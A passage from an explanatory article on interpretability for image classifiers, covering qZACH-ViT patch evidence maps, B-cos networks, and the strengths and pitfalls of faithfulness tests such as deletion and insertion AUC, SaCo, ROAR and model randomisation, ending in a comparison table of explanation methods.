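| | Average: 1 | Average: 0.5 | Average: 0.625 | Sum: 1 |

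The stage logits are 1 and 0.5, so the final logit is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, which is also the average of the combined raw evidence. The displayed values add up to 1 for every image and class, whatever the logit is. Angelakis states that the exact sum holds only for the raw evidence.

The conversion also removes the scores' sign and overall level. Patch 4 counts against the class, but the map shows it as a small positive number, which looks like weak support. If every score in both stages were lower by 2, the logit would fall from 0.625 to −1.375, but the map would not change. A class with a very low logit can therefore have a heat map as vivid as the predicted class's.

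Angelakis also states that the displayed maps preserve the order of the patches. This is true within one stage, because a higher score always gets a larger share, but it can fail when the stages are mixed. In the table, patch 1 has the most raw evidence, but patch 2 is the brightest on the map. Patch 1 already has more than 99.9% of the shares in stage 1. Since that stage has a weight of 0.25, raising patch 1's score from 8 to 80 can't lift its contribution to the map from that stage above 0.25, although its raw evidence can keep growing.

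A reversal can occur only when the two stages rank the patches differently, because the mixture preserves any order they share. How often this happens in trained models is unknown, as Angelakis doesn't compare the two rankings. Reversals would be easy to prevent. A program could mix the raw scores first and apply the softmax once, which keeps the order. Or it could display the combined raw evidence in two colours, one for and one against, which would also keep the sign and the exact sum.

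### One matrix for each image

The patch scores of qZACH-ViT divide the logit among tokens near the end of the network. B-cos networks carry the division all the way back to the pixels. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, introduced them by changing the basic unit of the network. An ordinary unit multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The result, wᵀx, equals the length of the weight vector, times the length of the input vector, times the cosine of the angle between them. It can be large because the weights point in the same direction as the input, or merely because the weights are large. A B-cos unit rules out the latter by scaling the weights to length 1, and it shrinks the output when the directions differ:

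B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the scaled weight vector and B is a number that the developer chooses. B = 1 gives a plain linear unit.

Suppose a B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) receives the input (3, 4), which has length 5. The dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the input and give 5, the highest output any B-cos unit can produce from this input.

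Because of that upper limit, training aligns the weights with the images. The training objective, binary cross-entropy, rewards a high logit for the correct class and a low one for every other class. An ordinary network can raise a logit by enlarging its weights, but a B-cos unit reaches its maximum only when its weights line up with its input, and the whole network reaches its maximum only when every unit does. So training pushes the weights towards patterns that are typical of the class. A larger B increases this pressure. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4% but made the maps better at locating the object.

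For one particular image, every cosine is just a number. Each layer then amounts to multiplying its input by a matrix, namely the layer's scaled weights with each row shrunk by its own cosine factor. A series of matrix multiplications collapses into one:

f(x) = W̃_L ⋯ W̃₂ W̃₁ x = W(x) x

Each row of W(x) is the explanation for one class. Multiplying that row entry by entry with the image gives each pixel's contribution, and the contributions add up to the class's logit.

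Consider two layers with B = 2 and the same input, (3, 4). The first layer has two units, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The first unit outputs 5. The second unit's weights are at right angles to the input, so it outputs 0 and its row in the matrix shrinks to (0, 0). In the second layer, a class unit with weights (0.8, 0.6) receives (5, 0). The ordinary product is 4 and the cosine is 0.8. Scaling by the cosine gives a logit of 3.2 and a row of (0.64, 0.48). Multiplying the two layers' matrices gives the row for this class, 0.64 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.48 × (0, 0) = (0.384, 0.512). The two input values therefore contribute 0.384 × 3 = 1.152 and 0.512 × 4 = 2.048, which add up to the logit of 3.2.

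Multiplying by the pixel value normally gives every black pixel a contribution of zero, as in Integrated Gradients with a black reference. Böhle and colleagues avoid this by storing six values per pixel, the red, green and blue levels and one minus each level, so that a black pixel carries as much signal as a white one.

*FaCT* (2025) combines B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of concepts from a network's internal features. It still uses the row for a class as the explanation for that class. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends the method to networks that process graphs.

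### Reading the matrix takes a backward pass

The forward pass computes the product W(x)x layer by layer without ever forming W(x). For a 224 by 224 image with six values per pixel and 1,000 classes, the full matrix would have about 301 million entries. Working backwards through the layers from one class's logit gives the row for that class. According to the supplement to Böhle and colleagues' 2022 paper, this takes a single forward and backward pass. Each further class takes another backward pass, whereas qZACH-ViT produces the explanations for all classes at once.

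The backward pass has to treat the cosine factors as fixed numbers, whereas in the ordinary gradient they change with the input. For vision transformers, *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) separates a layer's gradient into the matrix that the layer applied to this input and a term for how that matrix would change with the input.

The unit with weights (1, 0) shows that the choice matters. For the input (3, 4), its output is 1.8. The fixed-matrix reading assigns 1.8 to the first component and 0 to the second, while multiplying the ordinary gradient by the input assigns 2.952 and −1.152. Both pairs add up to 1.8, but the fixed-matrix reading leaves out the effect of the second component, which lowers the output from 3 to 1.8 by turning the input away from the weights.

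Wróbel and colleagues deliberately leave out the extra term because they want to explain the transformation behind a specific prediction. They argue that the term mostly measures sensitivity to tiny changes and makes maps unstable. This reasoning is sensible for explaining how the network weighted the pixels in the image, but less convincing for working out what would happen without some of them, because removing pixels also changes the weights.

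B-cos networks need a separate backward pass to compute their explanations, as many post-hoc methods do. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge this, but they call their maps model-inherent because they designed the network to be explained this way. An explanation can therefore be called built-in because of the network's design, even if it needs its own backward pass. Attention rollout, which counts as post-hoc, also multiplies matrices, but only the B-cos product reproduces the logit.

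### What alignment adds to an exact sum

Exact linear summaries are not unique to B-cos networks. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, note that any network built from linear layers and ReLU also acts on each image as a single matrix, plus a constant if the layers have bias terms (numbers added regardless of the input). Wróbel and colleagues write ordinary vision transformers in a similar form. These matrices are accurate but tend to look like noise. *B-cos GNNs* notes that a ReLU network's weights at a given input generally can't be interpreted as aligning with that input. B-cos training encourages the relevant row of the matrix to resemble the object, closely enough that Böhle and colleagues can display it as a colour picture. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this makes the map more plausible, though the exact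 sum was already available without B-cos training, at least in networks without bias terms.

A map of pixel contributions omits what bias terms add to the logits. In the small networks with bias terms examined in the 2023 paper, those terms accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits in some cases. Böhle and colleagues therefore removed the bias terms from their convolutional networks. In place of bias terms, some networks then used large positive contributions from the edges of the image for every class, and used the object's features mainly to lower the logits of the wrong classes. The maps showed this correctly, but were hard for people to interpret.

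The researchers responded by changing the training targets so that collecting negative evidence was less useful for meeting them, and the retrained networks' maps focused on the objects. Even if this meant adjusting the model until its explanations looked right, I think that is better than adjusting the explanations, because the retrained network uses the image differently.

The gap is smaller in transformers. Attention fits the scheme because, for a given image, the attention weights are also numbers that multiply the tokens. But most vision transformers add a learned position vector to each token, which doesn't come from the image. Böhle and colleagues keep these vectors and acknowledge that the pixel contributions are then incomplete. They report that this did not make the maps harder to interpret, which is a weaker property than an exact sum. qZACH-ViT has no position vectors. Adding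 them would not leave a gap either, because the model divides the logit among processed tokens, and each token's score includes everything that has entered the token by then.

### The price in accuracy, parameters and retraining

The evidence heads of qZACH-ViT add only 129 to 1,419 parameters to the matching ZACH-ViT, bringing the total to about 0.25 million. All of the added parameters are in the first head, which has 128 weights and one constant for each output, and between one and eleven outputs depending on the task. The second head replaces the old classifier, so it adds none to the total. Running the small nonlinear network on every patch instead of once adds some arithmetic but no parameters.

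Angelakis found no loss of accuracy. He trained both models from scratch on seven medical datasets, with 50 images per class and ten random seeds. On blood cells, the average macro-F1, which weights all classes equally and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.675 to 0.723. The averages rose on the other six datasets too, and qZACH-ViT did better in 53 of 70 paired runs. After correction for multiple tests, the gain was statistically significant on two of the seven.

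This gain can't be attributed to the evidence heads, because qZACH-ViT also trained with simulated 8-bit arithmetic and its reported scores come from the converted 8-bit version. Its scores were also low on some tasks, such as 0.262 on retinal scans with four classes. Evidence heads probably don't reduce performance much in small models trained on little data, but these results provide little evidence about large models.

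Training the model to give steadier maps takes additional computation. Angelakis tested an added objective that rewards agreement between the maps of the two stages, and between maps computed at low and full precision. It requires a second forward pass for each training batch. In one version, the parameter changes favored by this objective conflicted with those favored by classification in 45.9% of batches on average, and his procedure removes the conflicting part. The resulting models had the largest average gain over ZACH-ViT, 0.037, though they were not the best on every dataset. So a developer can pursue both goals without a visible loss, even though they often conflict during training.

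B-cos networks have been studied for longer, and their drawbacks are more varied. These results are from 2023 on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. An epoch is one run through the training images.

| B-cos network | Training epochs | Accuracy (%) | Difference from the ordinary network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90 | 75.9 | −0.2 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 100 | 75.6 | −2.0 |
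| ResNet-152 | 600 | 80.2 | −2.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 600 | 77.5 | −5.0 |
| ViT-Tiny | 90 | 60.0 | −10.3 |
| ViT-Base | 90 | 74.4 | −0.9 |
| ViT-Base with four convolutional layers in front | 90 | 77.1 | +0.3 |

The loss in accuracy is severe in the smallest transformers and nearly disappears in the larger ones, which is a problem for anyone who needs a compact model. Böhle and colleagues point out that most convolutional networks lose no accuracy compared with ordinary ones trained without bias terms, and ResNet-50 gains 2.4 points. This comparison helps locate the cause of the loss, but a user choosing between finished models would compare against ordinary networks with bias terms, which are more accurate. They suggest that ConvNeXt loses accuracy because other researchers had tuned its training recipe for the original design. That may well be true, but it is unconfirmed.

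The number of parameters depends on the version. In 2022, Böhle and colleagues usually replaced each unit with two B-cos units and passed on the larger output. This doubled DenseNet-121 from 7.9 to 15.8 million parameters, and its accuracy was 74.3%, against 74.4% for the ordinary version. With single units, which kept the network at its original size, accuracy was 72.6%. Most of the 2023 networks use single units and so avoid the doubling. The 2022 paper also reports that the extra calculations made training and prediction up to 60% slower than in ordinary networks of the same size. The slowdown affects every prediction, even when nobody asks for an explanation, though the researchers expected better code to reduce it.

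Retraining is probably the largest expense for an organisation that already has a working classifier. Both designs originally required training from scratch. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) instead convert a trained network and continue training it. They report maps as interpretable as those of B-cos networks trained from scratch, often with better accuracy and with much less training. They also converted CLIP, a large model that matches images with text, using limited data and computing power. The method still requires the model file and suitable training images, which the buyer of a finished medical classifier may not have.

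Some networks can show patch evidence without retraining. Many convolutional classifiers end by averaging their features over the image and applying a single linear layer. Swapping these two steps does not change the result, as Böhle and colleagues note in describing their own setup. A developer can therefore apply the layer at each position first and read off a score for each region without changing any prediction. ZACH-ViT has a nonlinear step after the average, so it had to be made into a new model to show this evidence.

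## How is faithfulness tested by removing parts of the image, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Most tests of faithfulness hide the patches that a map ranks highest and record how far the class score falls. They work for both built-in and post-hoc maps, because they need only the map, the image and a model that can be rerun on altered copies of the image.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two most popular tests in the paper that introduced RISE. The deletion test has four steps:

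1. Rank the patches by their scores on the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked patch with a fill value, such as black, and record the class score.
3. Replace the next patch as well, and continue until nothing of the image is left.
4. Plot the class score against the fraction removed and measure the area under the curve.

This area is the deletion AUC. A good map makes the curve fall early, so lower is better.

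Suppose four patches contribute 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to an additive score. Removing them in the right order, largest first, lowers the score from 1 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The average heights of the curve over the four steps are 0.7, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so the area under the curve (AUC) is their mean, 0.30. In reverse order the score falls to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and the AUC is 0.70. A random order gives 0.50 on average, because the AUCs of any order and its reverse add up to 1.

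The insertion test starts from a completely filled image and restores the highest-ranked patches first. The curve should rise early, so a higher insertion AUC is better. The right order in the example gives 0.70. The two tests also normally use different fill values. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) follows the RISE paper's convention of filling with black for deletion and with a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

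Removing pixels one at a time from a 224 by 224 image would take 50,176 forward passes, so researchers usually remove many at each step. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) remove a tenth of the pixels at a time and compute the AUC from accuracy over many images instead of the class score for one.

### Why a random map must be reported

A deletion AUC means little unless it is compared with the AUC of a random map on the same model. The two made-up classifiers from earlier both use two lobes of a nucleus and ignore a background patch, so the best map for either classifier ranks both lobes above the background.

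| Classifier | Deletion AUC, best map | Deletion AUC, random map on average |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, four patches | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Either lobe suffices | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Needs both lobes | 0.17 | 0.28 |

On the classifier that needs both lobes, a random map scores better than a perfect map does on either of the other two classifiers. The classifier's confidence collapses as soon as one lobe disappears, so almost any order of removal scores well. Real networks also differ in how quickly they lose confidence, and some lose it quickly whatever a researcher hides.

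Wu and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on three vision transformers and three image collections. They report that the common removal tests fail to distinguish some advanced methods from random scores. A paper that didn't compare against random scores could easily present such a method as a success.

### Testing a fixed selection of patches

Two other measures test a selection, such as the two highest-ranked patches, instead of the whole ranking. DeYoung and colleagues introduced them for text in 2020. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write them as

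comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency error = s(x) − s(only R)

where s is the probability of the predicted class, x is the input and R is the selection. DeYoung and colleagues call the second measure simply sufficiency. Higher comprehensiveness is better, because removing important patches should hurt the score. A lower sufficiency error is better, because important patches should support the score without the rest. In the additive example, the top two patches have a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency error of 0.2.

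Sufficiency error and comprehensiveness can disagree completely about the same patch. For the classifier that needs only one lobe, a single lobe is sufficient but not necessary. Its sufficiency error is 0, the best value, but its comprehensiveness is also 0 because removing it makes no difference. For the classifier that needs both lobes, a single lobe is necessary but not sufficient, so its comprehensiveness and sufficiency error are both 1.

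Both results depend on how many words are selected, so DeYoung and colleagues also averaged them over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.

### Testing the size of the scores

Deletion AUC depends only on the order in which a map ranks the patches. For the additive classifier, a map with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gets the same 0.30 as the exact map, although its score for the first patch is far too low.

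Faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed in 2020, takes the scores themselves into account. The test replaces many random sets of patches, all of the same size, with a reference value. For each set, it records the drop in the class score and the sum of the map's scores for those patches. The result is the correlation between the drops and the sums, which ranges from −1 to 1, with higher values being better. The exact map gets 1 and the flatter one gets 0.87. Adding the same constant to every score on the map doesn't change the result, so the test suits RISE, whose scores have no natural zero.

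Wu and colleagues have a further objection to deletion curves. The lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels disappears only after the other nine tenths have gone, so the curve never shows its separate effect. Their alternative is the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo:

1. Sort the pixels by their scores on the map and divide them into groups of equal size.
2. Replace one group with the image's mean colour, record the drop in the predicted class's probability, restore the group and move on to the next.
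3. Compare every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score causes at least as large a drop, add the difference between their total scores to a running sum. Otherwise subtract it.
4. Divide the sum by the total of all the differences, ignoring their signs.

SaCo runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. It weights each pair of patches ranked in the wrong order by the difference between their scores in the map, so a mistake with a large difference lowers SaCo more than a near tie. Suppose two maps of the additive classifier both rank the third patch, worth 0.1, above the second, worth 0.2. The first map gives the four patches scores of 0.5, 0.12, 0.3 and 0.08, and the second gives them 0.5, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.1. Both have a deletion AUC of 0.325, but SaCo is 0.75 for the first map and 0.97 for the second.

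SaCo's weakness is that, like occlusion, it removes only one group at a time. For the classifier that needs only one lobe, removing any single patch leaves the score unchanged, so every comparison is a tie. The published algorithm counts ties in the map's favour, so even a map that ranks the background as most important gets a perfect score of 1. Exact ties are rare in real networks, but when an image contains redundant evidence, tiny and possibly meaningless differences will decide the result.

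Wu and colleagues found that SaCo's rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of four older measures, which correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. They conclude that SaCo measures something the others miss. That is plausible, but the older measures all remove pixels cumulatively, so some of their agreement probably comes from the shared procedure. A low correlation also doesn't show which measure is right.

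### Papers that reverse the order or the scale

Papers sometimes use the same name for different tests, and a lower deletion score is not always better. Wu and colleagues use "comprehensiveness" for a test that removes the least important pixels first, so lower is better. Møller and colleagues' formula for the deletion curve also removes the least important features first, and it measures the change in the output. If both tests use the same fill value, their deletion AUC always equals one minus the insertion AUC, so it adds no information. The usual deletion AUC does add information. For the classifier that needs only one lobe, the best map has an insertion AUC of 0.83 and a deletion AUC of 0.50, rather than the 0.17 that one minus the insertion AUC would give.

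Other papers keep the usual order but reverse the scale. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), a study of language models, measures the probability that the prediction flips to another class. *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that combine images and text, treats a higher deletion AUC as a sign of faster deterioration.

| Measure | Removed first | What it tracks | Better |
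|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion AUC, Petsiuk and colleagues | Most important | Remaining class score | Lower |
| Comprehensiveness, DeYoung and colleagues | Most important | Loss of score | Higher |
| Comprehensiveness, Wu and colleagues | Least important | Loss of score | Lower |
| Deletion AUC, Møller and colleagues | Least important | Change in output | Lower |
| Deletion AUC, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* | Most important | Probability of a flip | Higher |
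| Deletion AUC, *DEX-AR* | Most important | Deterioration | Higher |

A reader who overlooks the order of removal can mistake the worst map for the best. In the additive example, the exact map scores 0.30 if the most important patches are removed first and 0.70 if the least important are removed first.

### An image with holes is unlike the training data

The objection to RISE's masked images also applies to every measure described so far, because the score may fall simply because the altered image looks strange. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection to the tests in 2019.

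Researchers disagree on whether deletion or insertion is less reliable. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) treats insertion as the main score because neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial changes, small alterations that cause large errors. A map could get a good deletion AUC by highlighting a few pixels whose removal disrupts the network, even if those pixels carry little evidence for the class.

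Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, came closer to the opposite conclusion. At every step of both tests, they used the network's internal features to measure how far the altered image was from its nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images outside the normal range, while about 80% of the deletion score came from images within it. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of filler, so it tends to favour maps that bring the image back into the normal range in few steps. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and a large part of its score accumulates before the image has changed much.

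Both objections can be correct. Picard and colleagues' measurements don't rule out adversarial changes in the deletion test, because such a change can be small enough to leave an image close to the training data. But the measurements do make it hard to defend insertion as the safer test. According to *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025), a study by Nielsen and colleagues found that methods that did well on one of the two tests did poorly on the other.

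A network can also respond to something in a partly hidden image that it ignores in the complete one. *DECAF* (You, 2026) trained networks to do this with computer-generated pictures of shapes. The colour of the floor affected the networks' response while the picture was partly hidden but had little effect once it was complete, so a deletion test could count the floor as important evidence. In a separate experiment, networks saw pairs of photographs with the same object and different backgrounds, and both pictures appeared gradually. Changing only how the pictures appeared raised the total response to the background by nearly 80%. The part of the response that agreed with the difference in response between the complete pictures hardly changed, while the response on pairs where that difference was almost zero grew more than fourfold. This extra response could come from the unfamiliar look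 of the images or from pictures close to the border between two classes, and these causes can't be separated with this method.

### The choice of fill value

Picard and colleagues tested eleven fill values on ResNet50V2, a convolutional network, with 14,000 explanations. Five were plain colours, including black and the average colour of the dataset or of the image. Two were random noise, two were made by shuffling the image's pixels, and two by scrambling parts of its frequency spectrum. They also tested nine fill values on a vision transformer, with 6,000 explanations.

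On both networks, the deletion test's ranking of the explanation methods changed with the fill value. Insertion rankings were much steadier on ResNet50V2 and slightly unstable on the transformer. Picard and colleagues attribute the steadiness to the unnatural images at the start of the insertion test, so it is weak evidence that the test is reliable. They warn that somebody could choose a fill value to favour a particular method.

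Even when the score is linear, the pixel that a good map should rank first can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.2 and weights of 1 and 2. They contribute 0.9 and 0.4 to the score, so replacing the first with zero lowers the score more, and a good map should rank it first. Now suppose that, for the same model and image, the fill instead darkens a pixel by a random amount that averages 0.1. This lowers the score by an average of 0.1 for the first pixel and 0.2 for the second, so a good map should rank the second pixel first.

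Picard and colleagues prove the general version of the first case. The ranking that gets the lowest deletion AUC depends on the fill value. With a zero fill, maps that rank pixels by weight times value get the lowest AUC. For linear models, these include occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients. With added noise, only the weight matters, and they name the plain gradient as the best map. However, their noise brightens pixels, which raises the score wherever the weight is positive, so the reverse of the gradient's order gets the lowest AUC. Their result would hold for noise that darkens pixels.

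A good fill value is hard to find. According to Picard and colleagues, it should remove the information from a region without making the image look strange to the network. Among the usual choices, those that removed more information also produced stranger images. Some were hardly empty at all, since ResNet50V2 often predicted a class with high confidence when given an image consisting only of filler.

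Filling the removed parts of an image with a generative model can restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, but the generative model fills the gap with more snow. In one of their examples, removing a random selection of pixels and removing a structured one led to reconstructions with the same content, and so to identical deletion scores.

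Their own solution is to make a separate filler image for each network, optimised until the network's features just before the final layer are close to zero. It offered a better compromise than the fixed fill values, but the optimisation may not find the best image, and tests on two networks would use two different fillers. An earlier proposal was to subtract the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC to get a steadier ranking. When Picard and colleagues tried this with ten fill values and twelve explanation methods, the ranking still changed with the fill value. A comparison shown only with black squares should therefore count as unresolved until somebody repeats it with other fill values.

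### Do deletion tests favour methods that work by deletion?

Occlusion and RISE rank patches by hiding them, and the deletion test checks the ranking the same way, so there is good reason to suspect that the test favors these methods. If occlusion uses black squares of the same size as the test, its score for a patch is exactly the drop that the test will record when it removes that patch first. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* similarly argues that Value Zeroing, a text method that measures the effect of zeroing each feature, should in theory achieve the best possible score on deletion and insertion tests that track the prediction probability.

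This argument works for additive scores, but it can fail when patches interact. For the classifier that needs only one lobe, occlusion gives every patch a score of zero, so its ranking is arbitrary. Although occlusion itself works by deleting patches, its average deletion AUC is 0.72, the same as a random map's. Integrated Gradients and RISE both rank the lobes first and get 0.50, the best possible score.

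The linear case also suggests that a method gains its advantage from matching the test's fill, rather than from deletion itself. Integrated Gradients ties for first place there because its black reference matches the black fill. With the noise fill, the ranking changes, and occlusion with black squares loses its advantage even though it still deletes parts of the image.

Whether this advantage is unfair depends on what the user wants to know. If the user wants to predict what happens when part of the image is blacked out, a method that measures exactly this ought to win. The advantage is much harder to defend if the user wants to know what the network relied on in the complete image, because the method and the test share the same artefacts. If a black square itself disrupts the network's prediction, it inflates the patch's occlusion score and then appears to confirm that score in the test.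 Using a different fill value in the test from the one in the method makes this less likely. The overlap between method and test is greatest for explainers trained directly on deletion and insertion scores, such as those in *Learn to Rank* (2026) and by Møller and colleagues.

### Retraining, better filling and planted answers

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Lower accuracy means that the map's highest-ranked pixels were more informative. Because the new network is trained on images with holes, the holes in the test images are no longer a departure from its training data.

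But the map explains the original network, not the new one. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) makes this its main objection to ROAR. Suppose a classifier uses only the nucleus, although the texture of the surrounding cytoplasm would identify the cell just as well. A faithful map ranks the nucleus first. When the nucleus is removed, the new network learns to use the cytoplasm and its accuracy stays high, so ROAR scores the faithful map poorly. The holes can also leak information, because removing a closely traced nucleus leaves a nucleus-shaped hole. ROAR also requires many training runs. Comparing six explanation methods at five levels of removal takes 30, even before repeating any with a different random seed.

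Rong and colleagues introduced ROAD in 2022 to avoid retraining the network. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the hole blends into the image. ROAD tests the original network, but still on altered images, and Yang and colleagues rate it as only partly staying within the training distribution. The husky example is also a problem for ROAD, because filling part of a snowy background from its neighbours produces something that looks rather like snow.

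Yang and colleagues instead train the network on images stamped with a small trigger pattern, so that the trigger forces a particular prediction. A faithful map of a stamped image should highlight the trigger. To test a map, they replace its highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the unstamped original. This solves the problem of what to put in place of removed pixels, because the correct replacement for each pixel is known, and replacing the whole trigger gives back an ordinary image.

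They list four requirements for a benchmark: it should leave the model's function unchanged, keep images within the training distribution, have verifiable correct answers and respond to changes in the map. Their benchmark scores 3.5 out of 4, ROAD 2.5, and ROAR and the ordinary deletion and insertion tests 2 each. They chose the requirements themselves, so its high score is not very surprising. A bigger limitation is that a trigger is unusually simple evidence. An explanation method that finds a stamped pattern may still fail on a diagnosis that depends on the texture of a whole cell.

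### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check in 2018 that alters the network instead of the image. The researcher replaces the trained parameters with random numbers, usually starting at the output and working back layer by layer, and recomputes the map after each stage. If the map still looks almost the same, it can't depend much on what the network learned. A second version compares the map with one from a network trained on randomly assigned labels.

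According to *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, some explanation techniques were largely independent of what the network had learned and appeared to respond to the structure of the image. A map that outlines every edge in a photograph can look convincing for any network, including an untrained one. The check can expose such a map without needing a value to replace removed pixels. Attention rollout fails at the first stage because it never uses the final layer.

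Passing the check is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's parameters and present the output as a map. Any change in the parameters would change the output completely, so the map would pass but contain no information about the image.

A failed check is also harder to interpret than it first seems. Binder and colleagues argued in 2023 that randomising a network from the top down preserves part of its behaviour, because channels with large activations in the untouched lower layers tend to keep a strong influence on the output even when the layers above them are random. A correct map should then change only partly, and a method whose map changes more isn't necessarily better. Noisy maps may have an advantage, because they look different after almost any alteration. Hedström and colleagues have tried to repair the check. Yang and colleagues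 object to it, as they do to ROAR, because it changes the model being examined. The check is best used to reject maps that don't respond at all, and it is a poor way to rank the rest.

### Why the criteria conflict

Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Strange images and badly chosen fill values explain some of the disagreement, but Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which the criteria conflict even though neither problem is present. In their case, a score depends on four features, equals 20 when all are present, and never falls when a feature is added. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Shanklin and colleagues compare three maps using comprehensiveness, sufficiency error and infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change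 that a map predicts and the change that occurs. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency error use each map's top two features.

| Map | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency error (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

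A different map scores best on each criterion. The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, yet keeping only its top two features gives a score of just 1 out of 20. Removing feature 3 or feature 4 alone has little effect, but removing both lowers the score by 19.

Shanklin and colleagues explain the conflict by pointing out that a map comes without a stated claim about the model's behaviour. A user can read it as a prediction of how much the score will change, a list of features the score depends on, or a selection that is enough to support the score, and one of these claims can be true while another is false. They rewrite eight published criteria in a common form and find that the criteria differ in three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the map's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that these choices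 have to be based on the purpose of the explanation, not on a search for the one correct measure of faithfulness.

Their main example is the notice US lenders must send giving the principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. A method that splits the joint effect equally gives 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons leaves them both out. Yet correcting either of them would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The split may describe responsibility fairly, but it is a poor guide for an applicant looking for an error in the file.

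In the blood cell example, a pathologist who worries about a smudge over one lobe needs comprehensiveness, which tests what happens when the lobe is missing. Someone who wants to crop the picture and keep the diagnosis needs an explanation with a low sufficiency error.

This account is persuasive for conflicts between criteria, but not for every conflict. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the fill value is part of what the user wants to know or a source of measurement error. When explaining a loan decision, there are good reasons to compare the applicant with somebody who narrowly qualified. There is no obvious similar reason to prefer black squares to grey ones on a microscope image, so if the ranking changes with the colour, the change looks more like measurement error.

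A defender of built-in maps might also object that all eight criteria judge a map by how the model's output responds to altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues mention a rival view, on which an explanation is faithful when the model uses it to compute its output. The raw patch scores of qZACH-ViT meet that standard by design, whatever a removal test shows. But a user who wants to know how the output would change without a patch still needs to test that. Angelakis used several kinds of measure, including removal, sufficiency, stability and 168 randomisation checks, because he didn't consider any single score decisive.

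## What happened when built-in and post-hoc maps were compared on the same model?

Angelakis compared the built-in map of qZACH-ViT with six post-hoc methods and a random-score control in a single-author preprint from July 2026. All eight maps explain the same predictions by the same trained models, so any difference in their results comes from the maps, not the classifiers.

### The experiment

The images come from seven datasets in MedMNIST, a collection that Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) compiled from existing medical sources in *MedMNIST v2*. They show blood cells, colon tissue, skin lesions, retinal scans, breast ultrasounds, children's chest X-rays and abdominal CT scans, and each dataset has two to eleven classes. Angelakis trained on 50 images per class, so for the retinal scans, which have four classes, he used only 200 of the 97,477 available. He trained ten models per dataset,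 each with a different random seed, and explained at least 16 predictions from each of the 70 models, for a total of 1,200 explanations per method.

Angelakis used the version of qZACH-ViT that he had trained for steadier maps. Every method had to give one score to each of the 196 patches, and some needed adapting. Grad-CAM normally uses the last feature map of a convolutional network, so he applied it to the final grid of tokens instead. Rollout normally uses the class token's row, but qZACH-ViT has no class token, so he averaged over all the rows.

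These are his results, sorted by time:

| Method | Time per image (ms) | Deletion AUC (lower is better) | Insertion AUC (higher is better) | SaCo (higher is better) | Rank correlation with occlusion | Cosine similarity after slight input noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.4 | 0.376 | 0.376 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| Built-in map | 9.9 | 0.339 | 0.364 | 0.207 | 0.108 | 0.995 |
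| Attention rollout | 11.3 | 0.302 | 0.384 | 0.304 | 0.047 | 0.994 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.1 | 0.341 | 0.364 | 0.188 | 0.109 | 0.989 |
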